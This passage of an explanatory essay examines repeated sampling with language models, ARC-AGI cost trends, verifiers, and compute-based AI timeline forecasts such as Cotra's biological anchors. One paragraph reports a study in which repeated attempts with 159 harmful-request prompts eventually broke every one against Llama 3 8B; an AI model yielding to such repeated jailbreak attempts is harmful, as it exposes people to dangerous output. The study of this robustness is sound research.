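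Rumours of a much larger breakthrough began at about the same time. On 24 November Aaronson wrote on his blog that he had heard OpenAI or Anthropic might have a polynomial-time method for factoring on an ordinary computer. He did not know whether to believe it, and later crossed out the comment. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic suspected of breaking RSA") reported on 28 November that neither company had presented such an algorithm, and that a polynomial-time method could still be too slow to break real keys.

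On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of several systems meant to resist quantum computers. The company said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports that the results did not concern RSA. By early December nobody had published a classical method for factoring a 2,048-bit number faster than the number field sieve.

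## Repeated attempts by AI models

Brute force suits factoring because a computer can search systematically and check the answer with a single division. For most problems nobody has written such a search, but a language model can propose an answer to almost any question. Its output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. A user can run the model thousands of times and keep an answer that passes a check. Researchers call this repeated sampling, and they call a reliable check a verifier.

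A model can also use more computation by reasoning for longer before it answers. Each step depends on the text before it, so this work is mostly serial, whereas independent attempts can all run at once.

### The chance of at least one success

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

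chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the chance p that one attempt succeeds is 0.001, a 50% chance of at least one success takes about 693 attempts. Starting with enough computing power for one attempt, that requires 9.4 doublings, which take 9.4 years at one doubling a year or 16 years at one every 1.7 years. A 95% chance takes 2,995 attempts, or only 2.1 more doublings. For small p, a 50% chance takes about 0.69/p attempts, so halving p adds one doubling.

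If p is zero, no number of attempts is enough. In practice, a tiny p and a p of zero are hard to tell apart. If 10,000 attempts all fail, p is probably below 0.0003, but it could be one in a million or zero. Until the model succeeds once, a forecaster can say the gap factor F is large but cannot put an upper limit on it.

A better model raises p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, instead of the number of attempts. If a new model raises p from 0.001 to 0.1, the number of attempts needed for even odds of success falls from 693 to seven, which is equivalent to 6.6 doublings of computing power.

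### What happens with thousands of attempts

In 2024 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried repeated sampling on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of programs per puzzle and tested them on the example pairs. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that his system solved 50% of the puzzles. Without repeated sampling, GPT-4o solved about 5%.

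In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested the approach more broadly. They used theorems to prove in the proof language Lean, competitive programming problems (CodeContests), real faults in published software (SWE-bench Lite) and two sets of mathematical word problems. Models made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in most sets, but only 250 at each software fault, because repairing software takes many steps. The researchers measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt was right.

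| Model | Problems | Coverage, one attempt | Coverage, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH word problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia, all eight sizes | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

With eight doublings of computation, a weaker model repaired more of the software faults than the best system of the time, which repaired 43% in one attempt. Repeated sampling could also be cheaper. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and repaired 29.6% of the faults, while one attempt per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the same supporting software, cost $51 and repaired 26.7%.

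Gains on one kind of problem may not carry over to another. With repeated attempts, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters went from solving almost none of the MATH problems to solving more than half, though some of those successes may be lucky guesses, since the researchers checked only the final answer. A larger Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, solved none of the CodeContests problems. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models were trained on too little computer code.

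### Why the gains slow down

With 250 attempts per fault, 56% of the faults in SWE-bench Lite were repaired. If every fault had the same 15.9% chance of repair on each attempt, 30 attempts would have repaired more than 99% of them. The result was lower because the chance varies enormously from one fault to the next. The easy ones are repaired within a few attempts, and after that nearly all the computation goes into the hard ones.

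Three imaginary problems show the effect:

| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.00001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 70% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Each problem goes from almost never being solved to almost always being solved over a fairly short range of attempts. But the average across problems rises by about a third for every hundredfold increase in computation, or 6.6 doublings.

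In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out when success over repeated attempts follows a regular curve. Earlier experiments had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law, a × k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b depend on the model and the problems. Once most problems are solved, this quantity nearly equals the share still unsolved. Halving that share then takes twice as many attempts if b is 1, and about ten times as many if b is 0.3.

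This puzzled the researchers, because the formula for a single problem predicts a much faster, exponential fall. They tested 128 MATH problems and 159 prompts meant to trick AI models into giving harmful answers, and confirmed that the fall is exponential on each one. They then proved that the average follows a power law when the number of problems with very small p follows one too. One model, Llama 3 8B, improved faster than any power law on the harmful prompts. Every prompt had worked against it within the allowed number of attempts, so none remained to slow the average improvement.

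The result also lets forecasters use a modest number of attempts to estimate how p varies across problems, then calculate the rest of the curve. In tests on artificial data, this needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation than extending the curve directly. However, the method treats a problem with no successes as one with a small p, so it would have predicted eventual success even for a model that could never solve the problem.

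Later systems have moved away from independent attempts. According to Vahdati and colleagues, every system that scored above 70% on ARC-AGI-1 adapted to the puzzle while working on it, and the best entries of 2025 repeatedly generated an answer, checked it and revised it. Pang's system kept a library of 538 programs that had proved useful on earlier puzzles, which cut the language model calls per puzzle from 36 to ten. The formula does not apply to such systems, because p changes as they learn from failures. Combining different models can also help, because one model may solve a problem that another never solves.

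### Picking out the right answer

A problem counts toward coverage if at least one attempt is correct, but someone who doesn't know the answer still has to identify the correct attempt. A proof checker does this for Lean proofs, and test programs do it fairly well for software. Word problems have no such check, so Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer and using a second AI model to score the candidates.

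Neither method of choosing an answer worked well on large numbers of attempts. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts at each MATH problem, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The share for which the chosen answer was correct rose, at best, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Voting picks the most common answer, so if a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win.

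A scoring model or an incomplete set of tests has a different problem. Suppose a check accepts every correct answer but also lets through a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then:

p/(p + f × (1 − p))

If 0.1% of a model's attempts are right, and the check accepts all the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones, only about 9% of accepted answers are right, however many attempts more computing power allows. To raise that to 91%, the check has to accept only 0.01% of wrong answers. The check's error rate must therefore be lower than the model's success rate, which becomes harder to achieve as problems get more difficult.

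Even software tests have faults. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same repair. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they examined had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests.

### The objection from exponential costs

Charts of these results usually show computation on a logarithmic scale, where each step along the axis represents ten times as much computation. Steady progress on such a chart therefore requires exponentially more computation. The philosopher Toby Ord made this objection in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), where he called exponential cost "the characteristic signature of brute force".

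Ord was writing about o1 and o3, two OpenAI models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI had presented o1's results on a chart of this kind. Ord noted that its curves closely resembled those of Brown and colleagues, who had run ordinary models repeatedly. He guessed that o1 was better than brute force but found little evidence for this in the published figures. He thought a real advance would make the curve steeper or raise the level where it flattens, rather than reduce the computation needed by a constant factor.

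The objection is right about anyone who has to pay today's prices, but it is a weaker argument against waiting, because an exponential fall in prices can cancel an exponential rise in costs. Ord estimated how long this would take for ARC-AGI-1, where a preview of o3 had cost about $3,000 per puzzle and an untrained person would do the same work for about $3. Based on Epoch AI's rates of improvement in algorithms and hardware, he expected costs to fall about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold fall would take about five years. His best guess was that AI would exceed the preview's score of 88% at a human price in less than six years.

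### The test on ARC-AGI-1

The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles offer a good test of this forecast because the organisers publish both scores and costs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two runs of the o3 preview on 100 unpublished puzzles. The model solved 75.7% with six samples per puzzle, at $26 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, at $4,560 a puzzle. The larger run used about 172 times as much computation, or 7.4 doublings, to gain 12 percentage points. It took only about 11 times as long per puzzle, since many samples could run at once.

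A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle. The price had fallen from $4,560 by a factor of 392, which matches the reported figure of about 390 and equals 8.6 doublings in a year. Prices kept falling after that. The Gemini 3 Pro figure in the table comes from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), and the other later figures come from Vahdati and colleagues.

| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle | Fall in cost | Doublings |
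|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | | |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 | 390-fold | 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 | 2,400-fold | 11.2 |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 | 53-fold | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | by February 2026 | 84.7% | $0.17 | 150-fold | 7.3 |

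The last three rows compare systems with the cheaper run of the o3 preview. Those rows show a smaller fall, but it is still far more than Ord expected for the first year.

By October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 98.5%, according to AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI-1 Verified* (2026). That ranking lists price per token rather than cost per puzzle, so it cannot be used to extend the price comparison.

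The starting price is uncertain. OpenAI never sold the preview, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version, so ARC Prize had to estimate the price from those of other models. Its first estimate for the larger run was about $3,000 a puzzle. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, which raised the estimate for the smaller run from $20 to $200. Ord (2025) remarked that the cost everyone had expected to fall had risen tenfold, and inferred a new figure of about $30,000 for the larger run. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to the price of o3-pro, which gives the $4,560. Depending on the estimate, the fall to GPT-5.2 Pro was between about 260-fold and 2,600-fold, or eight to 11.3 doublings.

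On any of these figures, Ord's forecast was much too cautious. Within about 14 months, Claude Opus 4.6 beat the preview's score for less than $3 a puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues use a lower price for human solvers, $0.30 to $0.60 a puzzle. Opus 4.6 had not reached that price, but Gemini 3 Flash had, with a score slightly below the preview's.

Cheaper hardware explains very little of this 390-fold fall in cost, which is equivalent to 8.6 doublings of price-performance. If hardware price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, one year brings about 0.6 doublings, or 7% of the total, and hardware alone would have taken nearly 15 years to cut the cost this much. The rent for AI chips was also rising by the end of 2025.

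Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the fall in cost to running fewer samples in parallel, which they regard as engineering rather than a breakthrough in reasoning. Going from 1,024 samples to six does cut the cost about 175-fold, but when OpenAI made that cut with the o3 preview, the score dropped to 75.7%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for less than half the price of the six-sample run. Developers could use fewer samples without lowering the score only because the newer model was more likely to be right each time.

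The puzzles did soon become cheap to solve, but this was because p rose, which the brute-force argument gives no reason to expect. Some of the rise may be specific to these puzzles. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on three quarters of the public training set, and Vahdati and colleagues could not rule out that later models had benefited from similar preparation. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version with the same format, GPT-5.2 Pro scored only 54.2%, at a higher cost of $15.72 a puzzle.

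### Falling prices and rising bills

Costs on ARC-AGI-1 fell unusually fast. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues combined benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how the price of a full run of each benchmark changed over time among models with equal scores. They included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. They found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year, which means the number of runs the same money buys doubled every 3.6 to 5.2 months. At that rate, a thousandfold gap would close in 3 to 4.3 years.

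How fast the price falls depends strongly on the score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. An earlier Epoch AI study found much faster falls, from tenfold to a thousandfold a year, but it compared prices per token, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of the whole task. Newer models often cost less per token but use many more tokens, so the price per token exaggerates the saving.

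To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Any company can download these models and rent them out, so competition keeps their prices close to the cost of running them. Hardware lowered prices about 1.3-fold a year, and better algorithms lowered them about threefold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the algorithmic figure for the GPQA Diamond benchmark as 3.22-fold, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

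| Yearly gain from algorithms | Combined yearly gain, with hardware at 1.3 | Wait for a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.3 | 26 years |
| 1.54 | 2.0 | 10 years |
| 3.22 | 4.2 | 4.8 years |
| 6.75 | 8.8 | 3.2 years |

The original argument's yearly doubling is at the slow end of this range. But hardware supplies less than a fifth of the doublings in the central estimate. The rest comes from what Gundlach and colleagues call algorithmic progress, a broad term that includes better training data, new designs and distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output). All of these produce a new model, so someone who kept running an old model on newer chips would get only the 1.3 from hardware.

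Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts the five- to tenfold range but gives reasons it might not last. Models below a certain size probably cannot do general work, however well their developers train them. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so the price of real work may be falling more slowly.

The price of reaching any given score is falling, but the price of running the best models has risen between threefold and 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Both can happen for the same reason that a key of fixed length becomes easy to break while longer keys stay safe. A given score is a fixed target, while developers use larger models and longer reasoning to reach scores that were previously out of reach. Holding the cost of running the benchmark constant removes about half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond.

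The third version of the ARC test, ARC-AGI-3, has already restarted this cycle. It replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules the player has to discover, and every leading model scored below 1% when the test launched in 2026. GPT-6 Astra later made what ARC Prize called a step-function change, but R&D World reported that its two runs cost $26,098 and $18,817. More computation does not always help. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that a given model's scores typically level off as it gets more time to think.

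Whether rising costs are a problem depends on what work the models do for the money. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the cost of AI relative to the cost of paying a person for the same task had not increased across successive leading models, because the longer tasks that newer models complete would also cost more in human labour. Ord had earlier concluded, from what he called moderate evidence, that this ratio had increased. If Redwood Research is right, most of the recent progress would remain under a limit on spending per task.

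### One prompt per problem

OpenAI produced its mathematical results of October 2026 largely without repeated sampling. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that most came from a single prompt, which told the model to resolve the problem even if it was open. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent.

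The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive service for long reasoning. The model can therefore do a great deal of searching in response to a single prompt. Mowshowitz writes that, judging by the published summaries of its reasoning, the model spent much of its effort checking its own work. But nobody ran the model thousands of times on each problem and sorted through the answers.

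The model succeeded on roughly 9% of the problems, so OpenAI made about 11 attempts per success. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, each success required about 32 hours of computation in total, rather than three. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding solutions to ten open problems in August at about $2,000. That figure may need a similar adjustment, because it covers only problems that the model solved.

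These are still tiny sums for problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. The problems were solved because the model changed, not because computing got cheaper. A forecaster who had watched earlier models fail could not have used the price of computing to predict when the problems would be solved, because p could not be estimated without any successes.

The hardest problems took more effort. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions to the standard procedure, a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture. In September, OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours formalising and checking it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned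 about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the company spent millions of dollars on computing for that problem and the others that carry a million-dollar prize.

Mathematics also has an unusually good verifier in Lean, which checks a formal proof step by step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes 700 AI mathematics papers amid errors and questions") reports that about 42% of the main results came with such a proof. Among the papers without one, OpenAI withdrew three within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

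It is unclear how many of the roughly 3,600 remaining problems the same model would solve with more attempts. The 9% success rate can't be used to estimate this, because the easier problems have already been solved. If the model has about a 0.01 chance of solving many of the others on each attempt, 69 attempts at each would solve about half of those. If the chance is zero, solving them will take a better model. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has called on OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. With that list and the results of a few dozen more attempts at each problem, a forecaster could begin to estimate how many need only more computation.

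## Forecasts of AI that rest on the argument

Forecasters have applied the same arithmetic to AI as a whole. They estimate how much computation would match human intelligence, then work out when the growth of computing will supply it. F is hard to estimate because nobody has a finished program for human-level intelligence that only needs a faster computer. Most forecasters have turned to biology instead, since brains achieve human intelligence with a finite amount of processing.

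### Brains and evolution as measuring rods

In the late 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by starting with the retina, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina seems to detect edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions a second.

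Moravec expected machines costing about $1,000 to reach 100 trillion instructions a second in the 2020s. Widely available computers ran at about ten million instructions a second by 1990, so speed had to increase ten-millionfold, or by 23 doublings. Reaching that speed between 2020 and 2030 would take one doubling every 1.3 to 1.7 years. Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s.

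The hardware forecast was roughly right. Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 performs about ten times as many simple operations a second as Moravec's estimate requires, though it costs far more than $1,000. But Moravec estimated only what it takes to run a mind, which leaves out the work of finding or training the program.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much computing power it would take to create artificial intelligence by rerunning evolution, the only process known to have produced human intelligence. They put the number of neurons in all living animals at about 10^25 and calculated how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of their activity in one year. With a simple model that uses 1,000 operations to simulate one second of a neuron's activity, the computer would need to perform 10^37 operations a second. Their estimates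 range from 10^31 with cruder models to 10^44 with more detailed ones.

The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, performed 10^16 operations a second. That was about 100 times Moravec's figure for a brain, but nobody had a program that could use that power to produce human-level intelligence. The evolutionary search needed between 10^15 and 10^28 times as much computing power as the K computer had. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, or doubling every two years, and at that rate closing the gap would take between 100 and 188 years. Yearly doublings would cut that to between 50 and 93 years.

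Engineers could search with far less computation than evolution used, for example by selecting only for intelligence and leaving out the contest between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation such shortcuts would save, and thought it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. At the growth rate they used, those savings equal 34 to 168 years of growth in computing power, so the calculation does not really produce a date.

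One rerun of evolution may also not be enough. Every intelligent species will find that evolution produced it, however unlikely that was. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. A faithful simulation of Earth's history would then almost certainly fail, and running enough of them would take another 3,322 doublings. They think the evidence rules out many explanations of why intelligence might be so hard to evolve, but not all of them. As with repeated sampling, the number of runs needed depends on p, the chance that each run succeeds, and nobody can estimate p from a single success.

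### Cotra's anchors

The most influential forecast of this kind is by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, asked when a developer would be able to afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose effects would be at least as profound as those of the Industrial Revolution. She used six estimates of the computation required, which she called biological anchors:

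- The lifetime anchor is the processing a human brain does from birth to age 32.
- Three neural-network anchors assume a model that does as much processing per second as a brain. They differ in the "horizon", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has improved the model. It ranges from one second to about 32 years.
- The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
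- The evolution anchor is all the processing done by nervous systems since the first neurons.

Epoch AI's summary lists Cotra's estimates and the weight she gave each. She gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that all of them were too low. For the years after 2025, she assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and spending would double every two years. If algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years, the three trends add up to 1.3 doublings a year, or 2.5-fold annual growth.

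The table gives a date for each anchor. The dates are based on constant growth from the roughly 10^23 operations that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020. The last column uses a later estimate of how fast effective compute grew.

| Anchor | Weight | Operations needed | Date, doubling yearly | Date, 2.5-fold a year | Date, 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 2037 | 2033 | 2025 |
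| Short horizon | 15% | 10^32 | 2050 | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10% | 10^33 | 2053 | 2046 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2058 | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 20% | 10^37 | 2067 | 2056 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2080 | 2066 | 2037 |

For the medium-horizon anchor, the gap between 10^23 and 3 × 10^34 operations is a factor of 3 × 10^11, or 38.1 doublings, which would take until 2058 at one doubling a year. If the true requirement is 1,000 times lower or higher, it would take ten fewer or ten more doublings, and the date would move to 2048 or 2068. An error of that size is quite possible, because Cotra regarded the horizon as her largest source of uncertainty and its range covers a factor of a billion.

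The same error matters less when growth is faster. An error of a factor of 1,000 moves the date by 7.7 years if growth is 2.5-fold a year, and by less than three years if it is 10.7-fold.

Cotra's own calculation combined the anchors into one probability distribution and limited how far prices could fall and spending could rise. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Cotra (2022) later gave the result as roughly a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

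### Will the winning method use computation this way?

Cotra's forecast assumes that computation, rather than a missing idea, is the main obstacle. The best general reason to believe this is the history in Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*. Built-in human knowledge helped programs at first and then held them back, while search and learning kept improving as computers got faster.

Moravec had described an example of this in programs that read text. When ordinary computers ran at ten million instructions a second, the programs recognised letters by features that people had specified by hand. Once computers passed 100 million, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best later ones learned everything that way. But like Sutton's examples, the pattern doesn't show when future advances will come.

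Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, attacked the whole approach in 2021. He saw no reason why the method that eventually works should use the same amount of computation as a brain or evolution. He also expected that method to come from a change of paradigm, which a steady yearly rate of algorithmic progress cannot represent. People learned to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920, but not because some measured input had grown at a constant rate. AlphaFold's success with proteins was also a change of paradigm.

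One reply is that the anchors were never meant to identify the method. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he valued the estimate as an outer limit on the date, like any forecast that leaves out new ideas. Cotra made a similar point about her own model. She thought it gave too low a chance of success at later dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

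This reply works only if at least one anchor is high enough. The evolution anchor is the best candidate, but even it assumes that the evolutionary search succeeds on the first planet. The reply also doesn't refute Yudkowsky's practical conclusion that, if people are looking hard for better methods, a date in the 2050s is probably too late, either because deep learning will succeed sooner or because something will replace it.

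In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute and found that there had been no change of paradigm and that improvements since 2020 had come mostly from more computation and measurable gains in efficiency. He concluded that Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but only for the first of his two reasons. The main exception was the arrival in 2024 of models that reason at length before they answer, an advance that Cotra's model had no term for. Alexander considers it too small to count as a new paradigm. Others think it is exactly what Yudkowsky predicted, because it improved AI considerably without a matching increase in the size of training runs.

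### Limits of data, money and returns

Other critics accept that more computation has worked but doubt that it will go on working. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of their arguments, including that models need good data as well as computation. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", and some of those gains, such as those from filtering training text, can probably be made only once. Ho and colleagues had concluded instead that most algorithmic improvements let models learn more from the same data, in which case data need not become a bottleneck.

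A second limit is money, because productivity may not grow fast enough to pay for ever larger investments in AI. Opposition to data centres is also already having some effect. At least 20 projects in the United States were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local protests.

A shortage of money or building sites lengthens D, which a forecaster can allow for. But a shortage of data might mean that no amount of computation is enough for the method, which would make F infinite.

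Diminishing returns are less of a problem for the forecast than they sound. Each doubling of training computation has added about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe the relationship as close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude. As with chess ratings, a steady gain per doubling is enough for the forecast. The objection would become serious if that gain began to shrink.

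### What the forecasts got wrong

Cotra greatly underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. Alexander, drawing on a 2025 review by John Crox that used Epoch AI's data, reports that it grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had expected 3.6-fold. Her 3.6-fold was higher than the 2.5-fold she forecast for later years, which fits her expectation that training runs would grow unusually fast until 2025. Her largest error was in algorithms, which became three times as efficient each year instead of 1.3 times. This error accounts for about three-quarters of the doublings she missed. She also left out the growing length of training runs, but her forecasts of spending and the price of computing were close.

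She had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for a transformative model, reasoning that progress would be faster on a narrow, well-defined benchmark. In the simple calculation above, keeping the 16-month halving time would have moved the medium-horizon date from 2049 to 2043. She wrote in her report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

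The blogger Nostalgebraist had noticed that weakness early, although his main criticism was that the forecast depended on Moore's law continuing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used single values for the growth rates instead of ranges. As a result, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

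The requirement is harder to judge, because people disagree about what counts as transformative AI and whether it already exists. The lifetime anchor looks too low. At 10.7-fold growth, developers passed 10^28 operations, in 2020 terms, around the start of 2025, and AI has not yet had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's. The other anchors remain untested. Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into an updated version of Cotra's model and got a date of 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current expectations, but agreement with other forecasts is much weaker evidence than an outcome would be.

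In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of more recent forecasts, including his own, against events. Superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Heads of AI companies were usually a little too optimistic.

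| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
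| AI researchers (median of a survey of over 1,000) | AI solves a famous unsolved mathematics problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd attributes his early mistakes mostly to underestimating the growth rate. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, but he often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also implicitly expected benchmark scores to keep rising by roughly the same number of points. If a score had gone from 2% to 4%, he expected a later rise from 10% to about 12% in the same time, but with steady exponential progress it may go from 10% to 20%.

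He was wrong about mathematics partly because he overestimated what a solution would require. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by December 2027, because he thought original discoveries might demand much more than difficult exercises with known answers. They turned out to demand only a little more. The researchers who chose 2054 must have overestimated the requirement by more than he did, or else expected very slow growth.

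Not all forecasts were too cautious. Epoch AI also checked forecasts made about a year ahead for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median was 20 percentage points too low. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme, has been one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

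### Can AI shorten its own doubling time?

A forecast with a constant D may be too slow if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In 2023 Tom Davidson added this feedback to Cotra's model, and the median date moved from 2053 to 2043.

Cunningham and colleagues investigated how strong the feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. In recent years, the efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled annually, but so has research effort. Each doubling of efficiency has therefore taken about a doubling of effort. For AI to replace that extra effort, a doubling of efficiency has to produce models that make research about twice as productive. Since a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Capabilities Index, each point has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

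The best available estimate is that each point raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. The gain would have had to be more than ninefold to reach the threshold.

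At 9% a point, each doubling of efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive, rather than twice as productive. AI's help then shortens D, but progress would still slow if companies stopped adding people and chips. The true figure is probably lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains. A separate survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. But the average covers a period in which the effect was growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI coding tools had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

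Several bottlenecks could weaken the feedback. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so more ideas may be of little use without more chips. By one estimate, 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Gains that depend on scale may also require larger training runs.

AI may also improve only part of the work. Suppose that training a model has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 1,000 times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, just as a serial step limits the speed of a parallel program. Progress would then come in spurts, and might concentrate in tasks with easy, reliable checks, such as mathematics and programming.

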